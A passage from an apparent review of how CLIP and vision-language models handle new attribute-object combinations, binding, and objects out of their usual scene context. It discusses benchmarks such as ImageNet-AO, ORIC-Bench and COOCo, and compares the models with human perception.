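| OpenAI's collection | 50.3% |

Random guessing would almost never be right, so all these models can name many combinations they have probably never seen. The best model, a larger network trained on LAION-2B, reached 69.7%. Two ResNet-50 models trained on much smaller datasets, CC12M and YFCC15M, scored 25.7% and 11.5%. A larger dataset did not always give a better result, though. Unfiltered CommonPool has about 7 billion more pictures than the filtered version, but training on it gave a worse result.

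The LAION-2B and OpenAI models in the table are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at about 75%, but 13 points apart on ImageNet-AO. LAION-2B may contain more varied pairs of adjectives and objects, or more pictures that look AI-generated. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Among models trained on WebLI, improvements that raised accuracy on ImageNet barely raised it on ImageNet-AO. Between a small model and a much larger one, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.1%, but ImageNet-AO accuracy rose only from 62.9% to 63.0%. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that changes to a network can help it with ordinary pictures and harm its handling of new combinations. But the small WebLI model was already good for its size. A model of the same basic design, ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B scored 60.1% on ImageNet-AO. The pattern isn't unique to WebLI, since one series of models trained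 on DataComp gained 3.5 points on ImageNet and only 0.5 on ImageNet-AO.

### Why the two accuracies can't be subtracted

The LAION-2B model in the table scored 75.3% on ImageNet and 63.5% on ImageNet-AO. It chose among 1,000 labels in the first test and about 23,000 in the second, so the 12-point drop can't be attributed to new combinations alone. Many of the extra labels are hard to tell apart. The adjectives include "purple", "purplish" and "violet", as well as "cement" and "concrete", and calling a purple crayfish "purplish" counts as an error.

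In other ways ImageNet-AO may be the easier test, because people had checked that each picture clearly showed its object and only 663 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained after filtering. The number of labels matters even between versions of the dataset. In the published version of their paper, Abbasi and colleagues report about 21,000 pairs and accuracies one or two points higher.

A fair measure of how much novelty lowers accuracy would need generated pictures of ordinary pairs, such as brown beavers, and the same number of labels to choose from. An earlier and smaller version of ImageNet-AO allowed a somewhat closer comparison. Abbasi, Samiei and colleagues (2024), in *Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP*, used only object names as labels, both for ImageNet and for about 50,000 generated pictures. CLIP models trained on large collections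 did better on the generated pictures than label-trained classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy. The researchers credit the captions, but the CLIP models had also trained on more varied pictures.

### What generated pictures add and distort

An image generator can supply thousands of pictures that would be impractical to photograph, but it also affects which combinations end up in the test. Only about one in seven of the original ImageNet-AO pictures were kept. People threw out the pictures that SDXL Turbo got wrong, so the test favours combinations that this program could draw. These combinations may also be easier for CLIP, since both models learn from captioned pictures.

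Changing the adjective can also change more than the named attribute. A chocolate beaver looks like confectionery, so if a model was trained on many images of chocolate rabbits, the beaver may be closer to its training data than the caption search suggests. A police van made of fabric lacks the metal and glass that help identify vans, so it is both a new combination and a shift in appearance.

### Separate features for adjectives and objects

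Abbasi and colleagues suspected that models do well on ImageNet-AO when their features are disentangled, meaning that different numbers in the feature vector describe the attribute and the object. If "purple" affects one set of numbers and "crayfish" another, the model can easily represent a purple crayfish even if it has never seen one.

One measure of disentanglement, the Z-diff score, uses pairs of pictures that share one factor, such as colour. If the features are disentangled, the values that encode colour should hardly differ between two pictures of the same colour, and a simple classifier can tell from the differences which factor was held constant. On this and several other measures, models with higher accuracy on ImageNet-AO tended to have more disentangled features.

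The researchers examined a few models more closely using Shapes3D, the set of simple computer-generated rooms. For each factor, they listed the 100 most important numbers in the feature vector, then counted the overlap between the lists. They also took two pictures that differed only in the object's colour and counted how many numbers they had to swap between the two feature vectors before the model matched each picture with the other's colour.

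| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-AO | Numbers in common | Numbers exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 63.5% | 2 | 40 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION | 59.4% | 7 | 90 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 50.3% | 3 | 5 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 45.8% | 6 | 30 |
| ResNet-50, CC12M | 25.7% | 15 | 200 |
| ResNet-50, YFCC15M | 11.5% | 21 | 250 |

The two weakest models have by far the most entangled features, as the explanation predicts. But OpenAI's models needed fewer exchanges than the LAION models of the same design and were still about 13 points less accurate, so disentanglement, at least as measured by exchanges, can't explain the accuracy gap between these two collections.

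Abbasi and colleagues also suggest that features become disentangled because adjectives and nouns are separate words. On their account, the text network learns to separate them, and training then moves each picture's features towards those of its caption. Consistent with this, the text features were more disentangled than the image features, and models with more disentangled text features tended to have more disentangled image features. This evidence is only correlational, since a more varied training set could improve both disentanglement and accuracy.

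### New combinations of objects in real photographs

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used real photographs rather than generated test pictures. They searched two standard captioned collections, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, for combinations of objects that were missing from a model's training data. They repeated the search for each training collection, including CC12M, YFCC15M and LAION-400M.

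An object counted as present in a training example if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. A test photograph or caption counted as new if each of its objects appeared in the training data but no single training example had them all. The models had to find the photograph that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photograph. An answer was correct if the right match was among the model's first ten choices.

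When models searched for photographs, they did about as well on new combinations as on known ones. When they searched for captions, they did slightly worse on new combinations. In both tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues could predict success from how often each object occurred in training, using the geometric mean of the counts:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a training collection has a million pictures of cows and 100 of unicycles. For a cow with a unicycle, the geometric mean of the two counts is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. To double this mean, a developer could add 300 pictures of unicycles or three million pictures of cows. The rarer object is therefore the bottleneck, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing the number of pictures of each object.

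They interpret the result as evidence that CLIP recombines what it has learned. Its success depended on how often each object appeared in training, even for combinations missing from training, which suggests that it had learned to recognise each object separately. Because the same objects tend to appear together in web pictures, a model could instead have learned "plate with fork" as a single thing. Such a model should do badly on a fork among unfamiliar objects, however many forks it had seen.

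The combinations may be less new than they sound. The researchers acknowledge that a photograph of a plate, a fork, a candle and a cat counts as new if no training example has all four, even if every pair of them is common. This may partly explain why 89–98% of the test items counted as new when models searched for captions, compared with 17–44% when they searched for photographs. The rule for deciding whether an object is present also misses objects that a training picture's caption leaves out, so it can count a combination as new when the training data contains it. The caption search for ImageNet-AO erred in the opposite direction, discarding a pair on slight evidence that it had appeared in training.

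The task is also easier than recognising the whole combination. A model that recognises only the unicycle can probably find the photograph of a cow with a unicycle, because few other photographs in the collection will show one.

### How often two things appear together

Pairs do affect accuracy in a stricter test. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly two words attract each other in the captions of LAION-400M, using pointwise mutual information:

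PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If "cow" and "beach" each occur in one caption in 1,000, they would occur together by chance in one caption in a million. PMI is zero if they occur together at that rate, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Dividing by the frequency of each word separates the effect of a rare pair from the effect of a rare object.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each with an ImageNet object and a second thing, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. This must be based on average accuracy over groups of pictures, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Larger networks reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4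 points.

Qu and Xie mention that the generator might have drawn the unusual pairs badly. This is less of a risk in their second experiment, where they pasted a small generated picture of a second object onto real ImageNet photographs, so the main object was always a photograph. The gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point but helped little on the fully generated pictures, so the model had probably learned to handle pasted objects rather than rare pairs.

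As with backgrounds, part of the gap may arise because common companions help the model, even if unusual ones don't mislead it. A dustpan is a clue that the object next to it is a broom, so a model that uses this clue will be more accurate on brooms pictured with dustpans than on brooms pictured with pineapples.

### Matching each attribute to its object

A model could pass the tests described so far by listing what a picture contains. When a picture has two objects, the model may also have to work out which attribute belongs to which object, an ability called binding.

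*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) describes a test in which OpenAI's CLIP chose among five possible answers for each picture. It chose the right colour and shape for 92.4% of pictures of one object, but for only 31.4% of pictures of two objects, even though the correct answers were the same colour-shape pairs. In the two-object test, two of the wrong answers were swaps, such as "red sphere" for a red cube next to a blue sphere. A model that recognised every colour and shape but couldn't tell which colour went with which shape would have to guess among the correct answer and the two swaps, and would score about 33%.

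Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 86.9% on the colour-shape pairs used in training but lowered it to 0.25% on the withheld pairs. The model had probably learned that the withheld pairs were never correct answers, much as models in other experiments learned that sketches never show lions.

These failures are relevant to benchmarks in which a model must choose between a correct caption and an altered one. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined whether high scores on these benchmarks reflect an ability to bind attributes to objects. They first built artificial tests in which all, some or none of the bindings had appeared in training. Across nine CLIP models, accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the bindings were familiar.

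They then examined three existing benchmarks. In one part of ARO, the wrong caption swaps two attributes, so "a brown cow by a white fence" would become "a white cow by a brown fence". Many specialised versions of CLIP are trained further on COCO, so they checked which bindings already occur there. The correct captions overlapped with COCO's bindings 79.8% of the time and the wrong ones 41.8%. If these are shares of captions, a program could ignore the picture and still score 50 + ½ × (79.8 − 41.8) = 69% by choosing the caption with a binding found in COCO and guessing when both or neither had one.

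Only 1.2% of the ARO examples had no binding in common with COCO, so the benchmark is a weak test of new bindings. When Peng and colleagues kept only the examples where all or none of the bindings were in COCO, the ranking of the methods changed. Accuracy also fell from seen to unseen bindings on the other two benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, though less clearly. "Unseen" here means missing from COCO, and the original CLIP's web training data may well have included some of these bindings.

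Other work points to the same weakness. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025), Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks and found that rules that ignore the picture, such as comparing caption lengths, did about as well as CLIP. According to *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), the best specialised models average 56–58% on a range of benchmarks, compared with 52% for the original CLIP. These specialised models were all trained further on COCO, and several of the benchmarks take their pictures from COCO or a related collection.

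### Why CLIP can recombine but not bind

Wiedemer and colleagues and Peng and colleagues tested different abilities, which explains most of the apparent conflict between them. To find a photograph of a cow and a unicycle, a model needs to recognise both, but doesn't need to decide which of them is brown. Wiedemer and colleagues expected that binding attributes to several objects might be harder to predict. ImageNet-AO doesn't require binding either, because each picture has one main object.

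A little arithmetic shows how a model can have one ability without the other. Suppose its vector for an object is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, and its vector for a scene is the sum of its objects. Then:

red cube + blue sphere = (red + cube) + (blue + sphere)

blue cube + red sphere = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

The two sums are identical. Purely additive features work very well for recognising a new colour on a single object, but they can't represent which colour goes with which shape.

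CLIP's features aren't purely additive. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that a classifier trained on CLIP's image features alone identified the objects in two-object scenes with 96% accuracy. The features therefore contain information about which colour goes with which shape, but the image and text networks encode it differently, so comparing a picture with a caption doesn't reveal it. The researchers also trained small networks to predict CLIP's features from a list of colours and shapes. For objects left out of this training, the predicted image features usually contained the right colours and shapes, but they contained the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned each combination separately instead of learning a rule that extends to new ones.

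Fine visual detail also matters. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures how much information CLIP's features contain about binding. This amount fell as the number of possible colours and shapes grew, and rose on every dataset tested when the model received larger images.

The disagreement about pairs of objects is harder to dismiss. Wiedemer and colleagues found little loss on new combinations, while Qu and Xie found a clear loss on rare pairs. Their tasks differ in difficulty, and Qu and Xie's 14-point gap is between the extremes of their scale, so comparing all known combinations with all new ones could easily show a smaller effect. The frequency of each object probably matters most, but the frequency of the pair probably matters too.

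Models of CLIP's type can learn to bind attributes, although CLIP itself fails to. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch, mostly on symbolic descriptions of scenes instead of pictures, and these learned to bind attributes in objects they had never seen. The successful models combined attributes by something close to multiplication, which gives "red cube" a vector of its own. To learn this, they had to train on about half of all possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. Web captions lack most possible pairs of adjective and noun, so they probably offer far less coverage.

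## Vision-language models asked about out-of-place objects

A vision-language model feeds an image's features into a language model, so unlike CLIP it can answer questions in words, such as whether there is a train in the picture. It can miss a train in an office, or report a ball on a baseball field that has none.

### An elephant in the living room

Object detectors were already making similar mistakes in 2018. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them into other photographs and ran detectors on the edited images. As they moved an elephant around a living room, a leading detector missed it in some positions and labelled it "chair" in another. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book in the room, and changed another object's label from "chair" to "couch".

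To measure these side effects, the researchers moved a pasted object across each of 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. They compared the boxes around the original objects before and after pasting, and counted the overlap as zero if an object was no longer detected or its label changed. The average overlap fell below one half at 20.6% of positions, mostly because the pasted object hid part of another one. Among positions where it covered nothing, the share was 4.5%.

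Some of the pairs, such as elephants and books, may never have appeared together in a training picture. But the errors also occurred when the researchers copied an object to another spot in its own photograph, so unfamiliar pairings can't be the only cause. Other possible causes are the sharp edges left by cutting and leakage from neighbouring pixels. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". The label changed to "cat" when the researchers blanked out everything except the cat, and to "dog" when they filled the area outside the cat's box with random noise. Random noise doesn't depict a scene, so surroundings can change a detector's output even when it has learned nothing about them.

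### How a scene can outweigh the object

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) attributes both missed and invented objects to a scene prior, which is a model's estimate of what a place is likely to contain before it uses evidence from the object itself. The paper divides a picture into the region where the object is, or would be, and the rest of the scene. If the region gives only weak evidence, the rest of the scene determines the model's answer.

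Combining the odds from the object and the scene, as with the blurred cow on sand, can produce both errors. The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose a patch of grass on a baseball field favours "no ball" by 3 to 1, but the odds that such a scene contains a ball are 9 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a ball, so the model reports a ball that isn't there. Suppose instead that a blurred shape in an office favours "train" by 10 to 1, but the odds against a train in an office are 50 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 1 against a train, so the model misses the train.

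Li and colleagues add that training may worsen the problem. If a developer scores answers only as right or wrong, expressing uncertainty earns no credit, so a model may learn to guess the answer from the scene.

### Fifty questions, then two thousand

For a pilot, the researchers took 50 questions from POPE, an earlier benchmark that asks whether particular objects appear in COCO photographs. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest. They then wrote 50 incongruous questions about the same pictures, keeping the correct answers the same. For a baseball field, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle", which was also in the picture but less expected there. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced "truck" with "sheep", which was also missing from the picture but more expected there.

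The models were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes").

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues calculate F1 for "yes" and for "no" and average the two. When both answers are equally common, this average is usually close to accuracy.

GPT-5's score fell from 100 on the ordinary questions to about 61 on the incongruous ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, fell from 98 to 58. These drops are probably larger than is typical. GPT-5 scores only 88.6 on POPE as a whole, so the 50 ordinary questions were unusually easy, and the researchers chose the incongruous questions by hand. There were also so few incongruous questions that a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 74%.

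The full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, and the answer to half of them is "yes". To find present but unexpected objects, the researchers ranked the kinds of object in each photograph by the area they covered and kept the half that covered the least. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the photograph, and asked whether each smaller one would be there. The objects for which it answered "no" became candidates. To find absent but expected objects, they found the other photograph most similar to the original. From the objects missing from the original, they chose those whose names CLIP matched most closely with the similar photograph.

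The table gives F1 on both benchmarks, then the share of correct answers on ORIC-Bench for present and absent objects. Grounding DINO is a detector that searches for objects by name.

| Model | POPE, F1 | ORIC-Bench, F1 | Present objects | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.55 | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.61 | 70.9% | about 87% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 71.6% | 82.4% |
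| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0 | 74.8 | 81.7% | 68.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 | 91.7% | 55.1% |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 | 49.2% | 82.4% |

(The paper's figure for GPT-5 on absent objects doesn't fit its other results, so the figure here is calculated from GPT-5's overall accuracy.) The three best models missed objects more often than they reported ones that weren't there. Janus-Pro and Grounding DINO did the reverse, so a single score may not show which error a model makes more often.

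Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind, built from COCO's training photographs. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model's F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.55 to 82.79. Nearly all of the improvement was on absent objects, where the error rate fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, while the share of present objects that it missed hardly changed, from 25.5% to 24.1%. Both error rates would probably have fallen noticeably if the model had learned to rely on the object more than the scene. It may instead have learned to answer "no" to plausible suggestions. Accuracy also rose on AMBER, another benchmark for invented details, but Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on 600 ordinary questions for comparison, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the incongruous ones.

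### Whether the bad fit alone lowers the scores

Li and colleagues argue that the fall in the pilot can't come from visual difficulty, because the pictures were the same. But different questions concern different parts of a picture, and a bat in a player's hands may be much easier to see than a vehicle in the background. Questions about absent objects have a similar problem, since a model that reports a sheep in the picture of a cow may have mistaken the cow for a sheep, whatever the scenery.

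Object size is a plausible explanation for the models' errors on the full benchmark, because the present objects are drawn from the smaller half of the objects in each picture. Small objects make up 44.8% of ORIC-Bench, compared with 27.6% of POPE, and large objects make up 14.0%, compared with 37.4%. The researchers compared the share of present objects that models recognised within each size band.

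| POPE → ORIC-Bench | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2% → 67.9% | 88.5% → 71.7% | 94.3% → 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% → 70.0% | 89.7% → 77.7% | 96.4% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% → 63.6% | 90.4% → 77.6% | 96.3% → 86.5% |
| Emu3-Chat | 68.2% → 38.7% | 81.0% → 56.6% | 94.2% → 72.0% |

These figures allow a rough correction for object size. GPT-5's recall is 87.7% with POPE's mix of sizes, and would be 84.7% with ORIC-Bench's mix if recall in each band stayed the same. The mix of sizes therefore explains about 3 points of GPT-5's 16-point fall, and about 3 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 14. This supports Li and colleagues' view that size isn't the main cause. However, the bands are wide, and objects from the smaller half of those in a picture may lie near the bottom of each band. These objects may also be hidden more often, or belong to classes that are harder to recognise.

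The same table can be used to test the scene-prior account, which predicts that a bad fit between object and scene should cause the largest losses when the object gives the weakest evidence. InternVL3 and Emu3 did lose the most on small objects, but GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B lost about as much on large objects as on small ones. Either a large object can still give weak evidence, or something besides the scene prior explains the difference between the two benchmarks.

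A closer control compares randomly chosen objects with those chosen by the ORIC method. When the objects were present, GPT-5 recognised 81.5% of the random ones and 71.9% of the ORIC ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 83.0% to 74.3%. GPT-5 had helped to choose the ORIC objects, but its loss was no larger than usual. When the objects were absent, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 84.5% for GPT-5 and from 97.2% to 83.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models therefore missed more present objects and reported more absent ones, as the account predicts.

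The method for choosing present objects varies their size and their fit with the scene at the same time. A cleaner comparison would use only the smaller half of the objects in each picture and compare those that GPT-5 classed as expected with the rest. An absent object can match a picture strongly in CLIP either because the scene suggests it or because something in the picture resembles it. The researchers manually checked 300 questions and found only six errors, but they rated just 82 of the 150 present objects as strongly out of place and 65 as borderline. The benchmark may therefore understate the effect of a severe mismatch and attribute to mild mismatches some losses in performance that have other causes.

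### A different object in the same scene

For *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) took COCO photographs without people or animals, erased one object from each and used an image generator to draw another in the same scene. The new object was similar in real-world size to the original and had low, medium or high relatedness to the scene, judged by the similarity between the words for the object and the scene. As a control, the generator also replaced objects with others of the same kind, such as a laptop with a new laptop. The dataset has 18,395 images.

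The researchers gave six vision-language models the coordinates of an object and asked them to name it. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 80% for both original objects and redrawn objects of the same kind, so redrawing alone barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 40% for objects with low or medium relatedness to the scene.

Accuracy was only about 50% even for new objects that were highly related to the scene, so most of the 40-point loss came with the change of object. The further drop of about 10 points from high to low relatedness is a better estimate of the effect of fit. The replacements may be less common things, or the generator may have drawn them less clearly. The scoring was also strict about names, counting "truck" as wrong for a car.

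Merlo and colleagues then covered parts of the pictures with random noise. For objects that fit the scene poorly, accuracy rose steadily as they added noise to the scene, which suggests that the scene had been a distraction. Moderate noise in the scene also helped with the other objects, perhaps because it made the target stand out. Removing misleading expectations therefore doesn't explain all of the gain.

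In a more detailed analysis of one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the scene had a limited influence on how the model named clearly visible objects. When an object didn't belong in the scene, the model's answers were less related to the scene, even when they were wrong. If the scene prior had simply replaced the object, wrong names for a misfit in an office would have been typical office things. The model's correct answers moved closer to the scene only when noise covered the object, which fits the version of the account in which expectations take over when the evidence is weak. The model's attention (the weight given to each part of the image) was also higher for objects that didn't fit, including ones it named wrongly. These results also held on VISIONS, a set of 1,136 photographs of real rooms in which people had physically placed the objects, so the image generator can't have caused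 them.

A scene prior requires a learned link between objects and places. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested this link from object to scene by showing two models a single object on a grey background and asking which of eight scenes it came from. LLaVA-1.5 was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL3.5 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the models named the object wrongly, they still got the scene right in 41.8% and 31.0% of cases, respectively, so the link doesn't depend entirely on recognising the object.

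Removing the usual background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. Part of InternVL's advantage with the full scene may come from the test's design. The wrong options were objects typical of other scenes, so a model that recognised a kitchen could rule out most of them without examining the object.

### People at a glance

People also recognise objects less well in the wrong scene, particularly when they have little time. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a word for a marked object. The researchers pasted each object into a fitting or an unfitting scene, or showed it with almost no surroundings. Size is in degrees of visual angle; a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.

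| Object size | Fitting scene | Almost no surroundings | Unfitting scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1° | 18.8% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.75–2.25° | 48.6% | 38.9% | 22.3% |
| 3.5–4.5° | 66.0% | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| 7–9° | 70.7% | 77.4% | 59.0% |

At every object size, accuracy was lower with an unfitting scene than with almost no scene, so the unfitting scene did more than remove a helpful clue. The accuracy gap between fitting and unfitting scenes was largest for objects of middle sizes, at 26 to 27 points. The smallest objects were hard to recognise in any scene, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

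Bomatter and colleagues tested the same pictures on their own model, CRTNet, which processes the object and its surroundings separately before combining them. Its accuracy was 21 to 40 points lower in unfitting scenes than in fitting ones, and it lost more than people did at every size. A standard network that received only a close crop lost less than 7 points at the larger two sizes. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison between people and models is loose, because people have decades of visual experience.

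Other experiments found much smaller effects. In one experiment in *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components*, a study of the brain's semantic system, people identified 96% of objects in fitting places, taking 671 milliseconds on average, and 94% in unfitting places, taking 698 milliseconds. The meaning of the scene seems to matter more than its colours or texture. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, people named fitting objects more accurately than unfitting ones on real scenes, but accuracy did not differ significantly on textures that kept only a scene's overall statistics. Most studies find that a suitable scene helps, although *The influence of scene context on object recognition* also cites work to the contrary.

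The scene-prior account therefore applies to people too, so a vision-language model's error on an out-of-place object isn't in itself a sign that it processes images differently from people. However, the closest human equivalent is the errors people make after seeing an image for a fifth of a second, while the models in these tests had the whole image for as long as they needed it.

### Results from 2026

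The effect also appears in a wider range of models. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared pictures of the same class of object in typical and untypical company, such as a dog with a frisbee and a dog with a spoon. They measured how typical a pair is by dividing its pointwise mutual information, the measure that Qu and Xie used for captions, by the largest value it could have for a pair that common:

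NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / (−log P(a, b))

P(a, b) is the share of COCO's training pictures that contain both objects. If each object occurs in one picture in 1,000 and both occur in one in 100,000, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the NPMI is 0.2. NPMI ranges from −1 for pairs that never occur together to 1 for pairs that always do.

On COCO photographs, models from five families, including detectors, CLIP-type models and vision-language models, scored 5 to 11 points lower when an object appeared with objects it doesn't usually appear with. The gap was smaller for larger models but didn't disappear, and more pretraining data didn't reduce it. As with CounterAnimal, the typical and untypical groups contain different photographs, so the objects may also differ in size or visibility.

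Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 further scenes, some with pairs of objects that never occur together in COCO's training pictures. These pairs are new to a detector trained only on COCO, but a model trained on web data may have seen them. They also trained models on pictures into which they had pasted objects, deliberately choosing unusual pairings. This narrowed the gap by up to 23.0 points on the generated scenes but by at most 1.6 points on photographs, so much of the benefit may be specific to artificial pictures.

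Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, report a larger gap on generated pictures of impossible or unlikely things, such as a boat in a bathroom or a burning ice cube. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models from 2024 and 2025, scored 60.0%, compared with 96.0% for people. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions about it correctly, so 60% would correspond to about 92% on each question if its errors were independent. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on ordinary generated pictures, but the researchers replaced some of the questions for that set with easier ones. On one type of these easier questions, models averaged over 95% even when the researchers replaced the picture with noise. Objects in the wrong setting were among the easier cases for most models, and objects in an impossible state or with a strange function were the hardest.

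The newest proprietary model in any of these tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the tests are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested an open model released in 2026, Qwen3.5-27B. They edited photographs to remove one of two things that usually go together, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and asked about the missing one. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.5% for the older Qwen3-VL-32B.

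This doesn't necessarily mean the newer model more often reports wheels it can't detect, because some of the questions are deliberately leading. One asks what the wheels under the skateboard are made of and offers "There are no wheels" as the last of four answers, so a model can fail by accepting the premise that there are wheels. Qwen3.5-27B did better than the older model at counting objects and finding differences between two pictures, which suggests it isn't generally worse at picking out visual detail.
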